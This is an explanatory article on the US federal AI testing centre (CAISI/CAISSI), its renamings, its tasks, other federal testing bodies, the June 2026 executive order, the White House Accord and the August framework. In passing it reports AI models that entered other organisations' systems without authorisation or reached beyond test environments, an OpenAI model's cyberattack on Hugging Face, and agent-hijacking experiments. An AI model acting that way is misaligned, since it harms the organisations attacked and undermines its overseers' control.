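# The US federal AI testing centre (CAISI) and its relations with frontier AI developers

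## What the centre is and who else in the government tests AI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models and helps write technical standards for them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has officially been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and on the frontier developers that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

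The centre has no power over frontier AI developers. They let it examine their models under signed, voluntary agreements that either side may leave, and they may disregard its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that nobody at the frontier companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre's staff.

### NIST, and the difference between testing and regulating

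Congress created NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, then renamed it and widened its work in 1988, according to Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. The agency specializes in measurement, and products from atomic clocks to computer chips depend in some way on its measurements and technical specifications. NIST describes its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness, and calls itself a non-regulatory agency, meaning it does not regulate industries or enforce standards, according to IEEE's *NIST*. A company that ignores a NIST guideline breaks no law unless another body has written the guideline into a statute, regulation or contract.

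The federal government has split up the work of testing AI, setting standards for it and regulating it, and has left some of that work undone. In car safety, a single agency does all three. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A manufacturer must meet those standards to sell a car.

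The centre mainly tests AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It produces a finding, for example that a model can break into a certain kind of computer network unaided, or that an attacker can get around its refusals through prompts. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it, when a finding can still change the product. Developers describe their tests and the risks they found in a system card, a report published with the model that sometimes includes outside testers' results.

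A standard is a written specification or practice. In a March 2026 briefing on its AI work, NIST (2026) presented the centre's draft *Practices for Automated Evaluations*, a set of methods for making test results valid, transparent and reproducible. Such standards are voluntary, meaning that evaluators may choose whether to use them.

The centre does not regulate AI developers, meaning it does not impose legal duties or penalties for breaching them. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary government access to some models before release. It did not create a licence for AI models, and its text expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Other parts of the Commerce Department have coercive powers. In 2026 the department used export controls to block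 two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but the centre was only peripherally involved in that decision, according to Transformer.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Much of the centre's current work dates from that period. NIST says the institute's output included joint pre-deployment tests with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. In January 2025 its staff published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads to make the agent do what the attacker wants.

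Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office that month, but the institute remained. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he presented the change as freeing innovators from censorship and regulation.

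Accounts differ on how much changed besides the name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's primary role as more or less the same. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has costed the centre's work, describes a mandate with more focus on national security risks and foreign developments. Lutnick's list of tasks supports both readings. Voluntary agreements, model tests and guidelines carried over, but the tests were now to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and two of the six tasks dealt largely with foreign systems.

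The White House's AI Action Plan proposed more work in July 2025. It recommends over 90 federal actions, more than 25 of which name NIST. These include evaluating Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, creating new security standards for AI data centres, and writing guidelines that federal agencies can use to test the AI systems they use. As IFP points out, the plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so its recommendations are not binding.

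The centre's third name came from a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

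The word "superintelligence" can mislead, because researchers and companies normally use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The order instead gives "SI" the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. An ordinary spam filter would meet that definition. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that the order changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. However, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact.

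Also on 29 September, the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by the six companies to control and audit their own frontier models. The renaming order does not mention the accord.

NIST adopted the new vocabulary quickly. It last revised its landing page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order. The centre's new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some other agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre's recent drafts follow the order, including one about "SI-driven uplift" (the extra ability that a person gains from using AI), on which NIST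 is inviting comments until 22 February 2027.

### A body without a statute, and its six tasks

An act of Congress underpins NIST, but no such act underpins the centre. One administration created it, and a cabinet secretary in the next renamed it and rewrote its mission in a press statement. According to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), lawmakers set aside $10 million for the centre within NIST's $1.85 billion. This annual funding leaves the centre's duties, its place in the government and its right to see any company's models to executive decision or negotiation. Several members of Congress want to establish the centre in statute, and MeriTalk reported plans for one such bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

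The centre's current tasks appear in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is to:

- develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
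- assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems have spread, and how the international competition stands;
- look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control;
- coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods and on the evaluations themselves;
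- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international standards.

This list is almost word for word the same as Lutnick's June 2025 list. It replaces "AI" with "SI", and it refers only to "NIST staff" where the old list twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner.

The evaluations the centre leads are unclassified, which leaves room for other agencies to run classified ones. The centre also has to examine American companies' models for danger while defending the same companies against foreign regulators. An agency can do both, but critics of a favourable finding will always be able to point to its role in defending the companies.

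### Other federal bodies

NIST described the centre in March 2026 as the "central hub" for model testing among federal agencies, but the June 2026 order put the most sensitive testing elsewhere. The centre chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose other members are the Homeland Security, Energy and Defense departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce is meant to pool expertise that the centre lacks and to pass findings to the agencies that need them.

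The order gives the deciding role to the NSA, which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. With the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA develops a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. Its director then determines which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

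CISA, the Homeland Security agency that defends civilian government networks and helps to protect critical infrastructure, mostly needs test results so it can act on them. But weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the government, CISA still had no access to the model, according to IFP.

The Energy Department's laboratories are relevant to AI testing because of their knowledge of weapons and their computers. IFP expects the centre to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests with agencies such as the Energy Department. The laboratories' best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, has a different purpose, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as using AI to speed up scientific research.

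NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has its own AI programme, which works on measuring the trustworthiness of many kinds of AI systems. It evaluates generated text, images, video and code, and has a project on deepfakes for forensic examiners. Its work overlaps with the centre's, since both evaluate models and write guidelines. In July 2026 NIST added a testing platform that grades models on data reserved for that purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

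The remaining two bodies mainly buy and use AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, has an agreement with the centre on evaluating models during procurement for USAi, a platform through which agencies use commercial AI. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*). The office supports Maven, a targeting and command system, and under its old name it offered military staff commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Outsiders can learn less about the office than before. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its redesigned website named only two officials.

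| Body | What it tests, or adds to testing | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | American and foreign frontier models: general ability, cyber, biological and chemical risks, security of agents | Developers, federal agencies and, when it publishes, the public |
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Trustworthiness of AI systems in general; generated media and deepfakes | Organisations that build or use AI; forensic examiners |
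| NSA | Hacking ability, against a classified benchmark | Security agencies; developers where appropriate |
| CISA | Helps to develop the classified benchmark | Civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Energy Department laboratories | Weapons expertise and computing power | The TRAINS taskforce |
| GSA | Models for government purchase, with the centre's help | Federal agencies as buyers |
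| Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office | Mainly deploys AI systems | Military staff |

### What the centre should be

Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole, and there are three main views of where the centre belongs in it. The first is that it should be a voluntary partner of industry, because companies will show more to an agency that cannot punish them. The second is that it should be an arm of the security agencies and the White House, because the officials who can act on a finding work there and the gravest risks concern national security. The third is that Congress should establish the testing body in law, with fixed duties and possibly the power to stop a release.

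The dispute is partly about values, but much of it depends on facts. Legal authority will not make the centre's results worth obeying if its tests are poor. Voluntary access is not enough if companies can withhold what matters, and a voluntary standard has no force if they can ignore it without consequence. Closeness to the White House might give the staff's findings weight or might distort them, so the staff's independence matters. In 2026 the administration fell out with Anthropic, whose models the centre tests, which raises the question of whether a technical finding still counts when the government and a company are in dispute.

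## The case for a voluntary partner of industry

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Vice President JD Vance and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, are among the officials who want the centre to help AI companies without policing them. They think government scientists should test the models that developers bring them, report the results, and let the developers decide what to do next.

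Lutnick set out this view when he renamed the centre in June 2025, saying in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute's guidelines had not been binding. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that the compulsory part of President Biden's policy was a duty to share safety test results with the government, under a 2023 executive order that Trump had already revoked. Lutnick's change was mainly one of attitude. The centre would now be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research.

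The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommends that the centre evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and it adds no authority to act on a bad result. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector (*2025 AI Action Plan*). The National Taxpayers Union, a free-market group, warned in its own *AI Action Plan* (2026) that federal capacity to evaluate AI was growing faster than the rules that govern it, and asked Congress for lasting reporting duties and funding authority.

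Kratsios told a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026 that the centre should concentrate on standards, the work that NIST does best, and complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models", according to the hearing record in Lima-Strong (2026), *Transcript*. He argued that most businesses will use smaller models adapted to finance, health or farming with data that frontier models were not trained on. A bank or hospital would gain more from a reliable way to measure its own model than from another government test of the newest one. When the subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, asked whether Congress should establish the centre in statute, Kratsios praised its standards work but stopped short of agreeing, as IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role* (2026) noted.

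By July, Kratsios's emphasis had shifted. He told lawmakers that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" to recruit people who can test models, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported. He did not mention new powers. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools.

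Vance is less opposed to regulation than his reputation suggests. On 29 September 2026 he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks earlier he had told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" reminded him of a Trojan horse. But he also said he wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that they would last (The Tribune, *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*).

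### Why a partner rather than a regulator

The first argument for a voluntary partner is that testers who cannot punish a developer can ask it for more information. A developer that shows outsiders an unreleased model exposes trade secrets and, if the tests go badly, creates a record of its product's faults. If the testers can fine the company or hold back the release, its lawyers have reason to hand over only what the law requires. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company also gets expert help in finding flaws before criminals do.

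This reasoning is plausible, but it does not fit the centre perfectly. Lutnick's statement also promised regular collaboration with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Commerce Department's export controls. The department used those controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, so a company has to consider that information it shares with the centre may reach the bureau. Companies also bargain over the length of reviews. The draft of the June 2026 order allowed 90 days and companies pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The final order set up voluntary reviews of up to 30 days.

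David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, says model generations are only weeks apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). A law that fixed today's tests in detail could be out of date before it took effect, whereas the centre can rewrite a voluntary guideline whenever its staff learn something. Kratsios also objects to a single set of rules for all AI, citing the EU's AI Act as an example. He would leave medical AI to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drones to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with NIST supplying measurement methods.

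However, a general-purpose model that can break into computer networks doesn't belong to any single sector, and the centre's tests concentrate on such abilities. A statute can also give an agency legal powers and let it update the technical details. The speed of AI progress is therefore a good argument against detailed legislation but a weaker one against a regulator. Robinson himself wants binding law because AI is progressing so quickly.

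The third step is the argument about competition with China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's White House AI adviser until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers, says mandatory testing would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as arguing that the FAA and FDA take years to approve products, and that "China's gonna win if we do this." Trump takes a similar line, and promised on 29 September never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

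How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. American companies would probably lose their lead if they had to wait several years, but the longest review in the drafts of the June order was 90 days, and part of it could overlap with a developer's own testing. Trump also said on 29 September that the United States was "leading by a lot". If so, a short delay threatens that lead less than Sacks suggests.

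### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's best-known argument is that the large developers want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which companies control the agency that oversees them or shape its rules to their advantage. A standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board. It never approved a new major airline in 40 years, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion article that supports Sacks.

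An AI audit or licence application costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so an expense that a large company can easily absorb may put a startup out of business. The experts advising the new agency would also come from a small circle with ties to the large companies. Kratsios similarly argued that having 50 different sets of state rules favours "deep-pocketed" technology companies that can afford to comply with all of them.

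In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI counterpart to FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers. He attributed the proposal to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and called its self-regulation a "fig leaf" for a government agency that would approve models before release.

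A month later Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Sacks replied that they should go ahead and do so. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted, he wrote that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He would rely on the courts and the market for discipline, because a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous claims for damages and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

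After the Democrats won control of Congress in November, Sacks also warned of censorship. He argued that regulators who can withhold approval can demand that a model suppress whatever they regard as disinformation (Freedom Bunker, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). Lutnick expressed the same fear in his 2025 statement. The objection is serious against a regulator with a broad mandate, but weaker against one that may examine only hacking ability and weapons knowledge.

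Regulatory capture has happened in other industries, but most of Sacks's evidence in AI concerns motive. Anthropic might gain from regulation and still be right about the risks. Legislators could also exempt small developers by regulating only frontier models. The cost would then fall on the companies that asked for the rules and on challengers close behind them, such as Meta, which Townhall considers the most exposed. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), written from the left, shares the worry about capture but concludes that the government should regulate without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

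A voluntary partner is open to capture by industry too. The centre has access to a company's models only while the company allows it, so its staff have a reason to avoid findings that would offend the company.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is the administration's fullest attempt to act on this view. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the heads of AMD and Palantir came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

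The 308-word text commits each company to four layers of control. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials and agreed on the dates below. The dates come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) and CNA (2026). "Alignment" in the first row means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

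| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
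| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the teams' and auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes faults | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

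The clause on hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time", but the signatories commit to them whether or not a law requires them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023.

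The Accord contains no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, and the four layers do not require their findings to be published. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". But none of the layers gives one company a right to inspect another.

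The external audit is also narrow. Under the Accord's wording, auditors assess whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a developer with lax standards could pass. The minimum standards due by 31 January may not solve this, since they are internal to the companies.

The four layers and the December milestones give the centre no role. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and officials from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, and none are from the Commerce Department or NIST.

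This is an odd result for people who want the centre to be industry's main contact in the government. The first of the centre's official tasks is to help companies write voluntary standards, but the signatories now plan to write standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring warn that meetings between the companies may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow down AI development. Amodei had suggested that the government mediate talks between competitors because of the antitrust risk. A measurement agency with no stake in the market would be a natural host for those talks.

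According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The administration would then have approved a body similar to the one Sacks attacked in August.

### Who picks the auditor, and who checks the promises

Critics on both sides distrust auditors that the companies choose. Sacks denies that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is independent, alleging that it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall wants Congress to ask who hired the evaluator. Yet under the Accord each company hires its own auditor, and no outside body decides whether that auditor is independent enough, so Anthropic could choose METR. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks nevertheless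 welcomed the Accord as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Defenders can answer that companies also hire the accountants who audit their finances, and investors still rely on the results. The comparison supports outside audits in general, but US law requires public companies to be audited, and a federally supervised board inspects the firms that conduct the audits. There is no national equivalent for AI auditors. California began building a state system in October, when it enacted a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring.

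The other main objection is that nobody outside the companies checks whether they keep their word. Robinson called the Accord "no substitute for hard law". There is already some evidence that internal safety teams can fail when executives overrule them. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The day before the signing, however, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves, at least when recent failures have drawn public attention.

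Trump replies that existing law still applies. "We automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that," he told reporters. The FTC, whose chairman helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, can also act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public pledge might count as deception. Law enforcement and the threat of lawsuits, which Sacks relies on, are real constraints, but they mostly operate after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds what it is worth. Preventing an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen matters far more than compensating the victims afterwards.

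### What would count as evidence

The claim about information is the easiest to test, because the same companies now deal with both voluntary and compulsory systems. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. The centre's lack of power is an advantage if companies show it earlier versions of their models, or more of their internal results, than they show those regulators. Otherwise, the main reason for keeping it powerless disappears.

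A serious adverse finding would also test this view. If the view is right, the developer will fix the problem or delay the release because it trusts the testers and fears the consequences of ignoring them. Releasing the model unchanged or ending its agreement with the centre would be strong evidence against the view. If the capture argument is right, small developers should lose ground to large ones, or leave the market, wherever audits are compulsory.

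The Accord's first deadlines will give a modest indication by the end of January 2027. Hiring an auditor is easy, so meeting the deadlines will prove little. It will be more informative to see whom the companies hire, whether they publish any of the auditors' findings, and what the White House does if a company misses a deadline. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says the centre has stopped publishing its research, so its own results may be harder to judge.

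## The case for testing led by security agencies and the White House

Some officials see models that can hack into networks or help someone build a weapon as a national security matter. In a summary of the June 2026 order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that such models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human help. On this view, people with classified knowledge should test the models in secret and report to officials who can act at once.

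The administration came to this position in the spring of 2026, after first dismantling President Biden's rules. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June order and a national security memorandum signed four days later as a "more cautious, custodial stance". New models prompted the change. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April because of its hacking ability, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks.

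### Classified knowledge and speed

Testers need to know the right answers to judge a model's output, and some of those answers are classified. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, somebody must compare its output with a working design, which few people have clearance to see. The NSA knows of unpublished software flaws and attack methods, so it can recognise when a model has found one. Testers without clearance have to rely on substitutes such as published hacking puzzles.

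If a test is published, developers may train their models on its questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score then no longer measures ability. A public list of the attacks that worry the government most would also be useful to foreign intelligence services.

Supporters argue that security agencies and the White House could act on test results faster because they have more authority than the centre. When the centre finds that a model can break into a certain kind of network, its staff must persuade other agencies to act. The NSA and CISA can start protecting the network themselves, and the White House can quickly settle disputes between departments.

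The argument from knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for biology, where much of the dangerous information is in scientific journals. The argument from speed supports keeping testing close to the president. The drawback is that the president's staff also have to think about allies, elections and which companies are in favour, while an intelligence agency can concentrate on what a model is able to do. The June order brings the agencies and the president's staff into the same process.

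### What the June 2026 order sets up

Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns defending computer networks. It gave the Pentagon and CISA 30 days to start strengthening government systems, and told the Treasury to work with industry to form a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates repairs. In July the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a similar scheme in which, according to the White House (2026), government and industry identify risks together and decide which to deal with first.

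Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to design the process, with the Pentagon acting through the NSA's director and Homeland Security through CISA's. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director) and the commerce secretary (through NIST's director). The order doesn't mention NIST anywhere else, and it never mentions the centre.

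The departments' first task was to build the classified benchmark of hacking ability. Before deciding what counts as a covered frontier model, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The Commerce Department has a say in how the benchmark works, but it is not among those the director must consult, so it is not guaranteed a say in which models are covered. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, decides on each model, or does both.

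The other task was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. These partners are meant to be defenders. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so that they can find and fix their weaknesses before criminals have the same tools.

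In the text published by the White House, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model first.

The order bars mandatory licensing, so officials cannot turn the framework into a licensing requirement without further legal authority. A later section expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Another clause prevents developers from using the order itself as grounds to sue the government, for example over an unwelcome designation. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but points to the "significant institutional architecture" that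 it builds.

### The draft that Trump declined to sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May. It had the same two main parts, one on cybersecurity and one on covered frontier models, according to CNN reporting summarised by NewKerala (2026) on 21 May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) adds that several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected.

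*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the text the president signed on 2 June is nearly identical to the draft that Politico published on 22 May. SiliconANGLE, however, considered the signed version narrower in scope. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, counted two notable differences: the signed version cut 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the designers had to consult.

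The executives therefore seem to have won a shorter review but changed little else in the design. The security agencies kept control of the benchmark and the designation.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American developer has trained a model far better at exploiting software flaws than its predecessor. The company wants to release it to selected banks and power companies on 1 May, and plans to sell it to everyone later.

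| Stage | What happens under the order | What the public text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | In March the developer asks the government whether the model is covered. It may also decide not to ask. | Which office to approach, and how nearly finished the model should be |
| Benchmark | Officials measure the model's hacking ability. They share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate". | Who runs the tests, and how long they may take |
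| Designation | The model passes the threshold and becomes a covered frontier model. | Where the threshold lies, whether the developer learns the reasons, and how it could object |
| Government access | The developer hands over the model on 1 April, for up to 30 days. | What officials test for, and what follows from a bad result |
| Trusted partners | The banks and power companies receive the model on 1 May. The developer and the government have chosen them together. | The grounds for choosing them, and who prevails if the two sides disagree |
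| Public release | The developer releases the model when it wishes. | How long the partners' head start lasts, and whether anybody publishes the findings |

The developer might worry most about the benchmark. The 30-day limit applies to models that are already covered, so the order doesn't stop the earlier benchmark stage from taking weeks. The developer is protected because it can stop waiting and release the model anyway.

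For everyone else, the largest gap is that the order does not let officials forbid a release after a bad test result. If they discover in April that the model can shut down a regional power grid, they can warn the developer, ask it to wait and help utilities repair their systems. To block the release, they would need another law, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic that same June.

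### The August framework

The framework was supposed to fill many of these gaps. The administration finished it by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended and agreed to the arrangement. Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people who were briefed.

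Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, gives the most detailed account. According to its sources, a covered frontier model is a closed model (one whose developer does not release the underlying files) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review the models, which stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The officials asked for models as close to public release as possible.

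Employees would have limited access to a model during those 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would be a considerable burden, since companies use unreleased models in their own work. It would also touch on a risk that most regulatory proposals ignore, that of companies using a powerful model internally before anyone outside has examined it.

The order set a threshold for hacking ability alone, whereas the "national security risks" in this definition might include biological weapons. The order also applied to AI models in general, while the framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework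 means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for these Chinese models, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. The administration has considered other tools, including trade restrictions and an official advisory against using Chinese models.

American developers of open models complain instead that they are unsure whether they may submit a model for testing, and they fear that customers will prefer closed products that appear to have the government's approval.

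The White House has given little explanation for its secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark and lets officials restrict who knows the threshold, but it does not classify the framework. Asked about this for Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Even the companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final document and have had to rely partly on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

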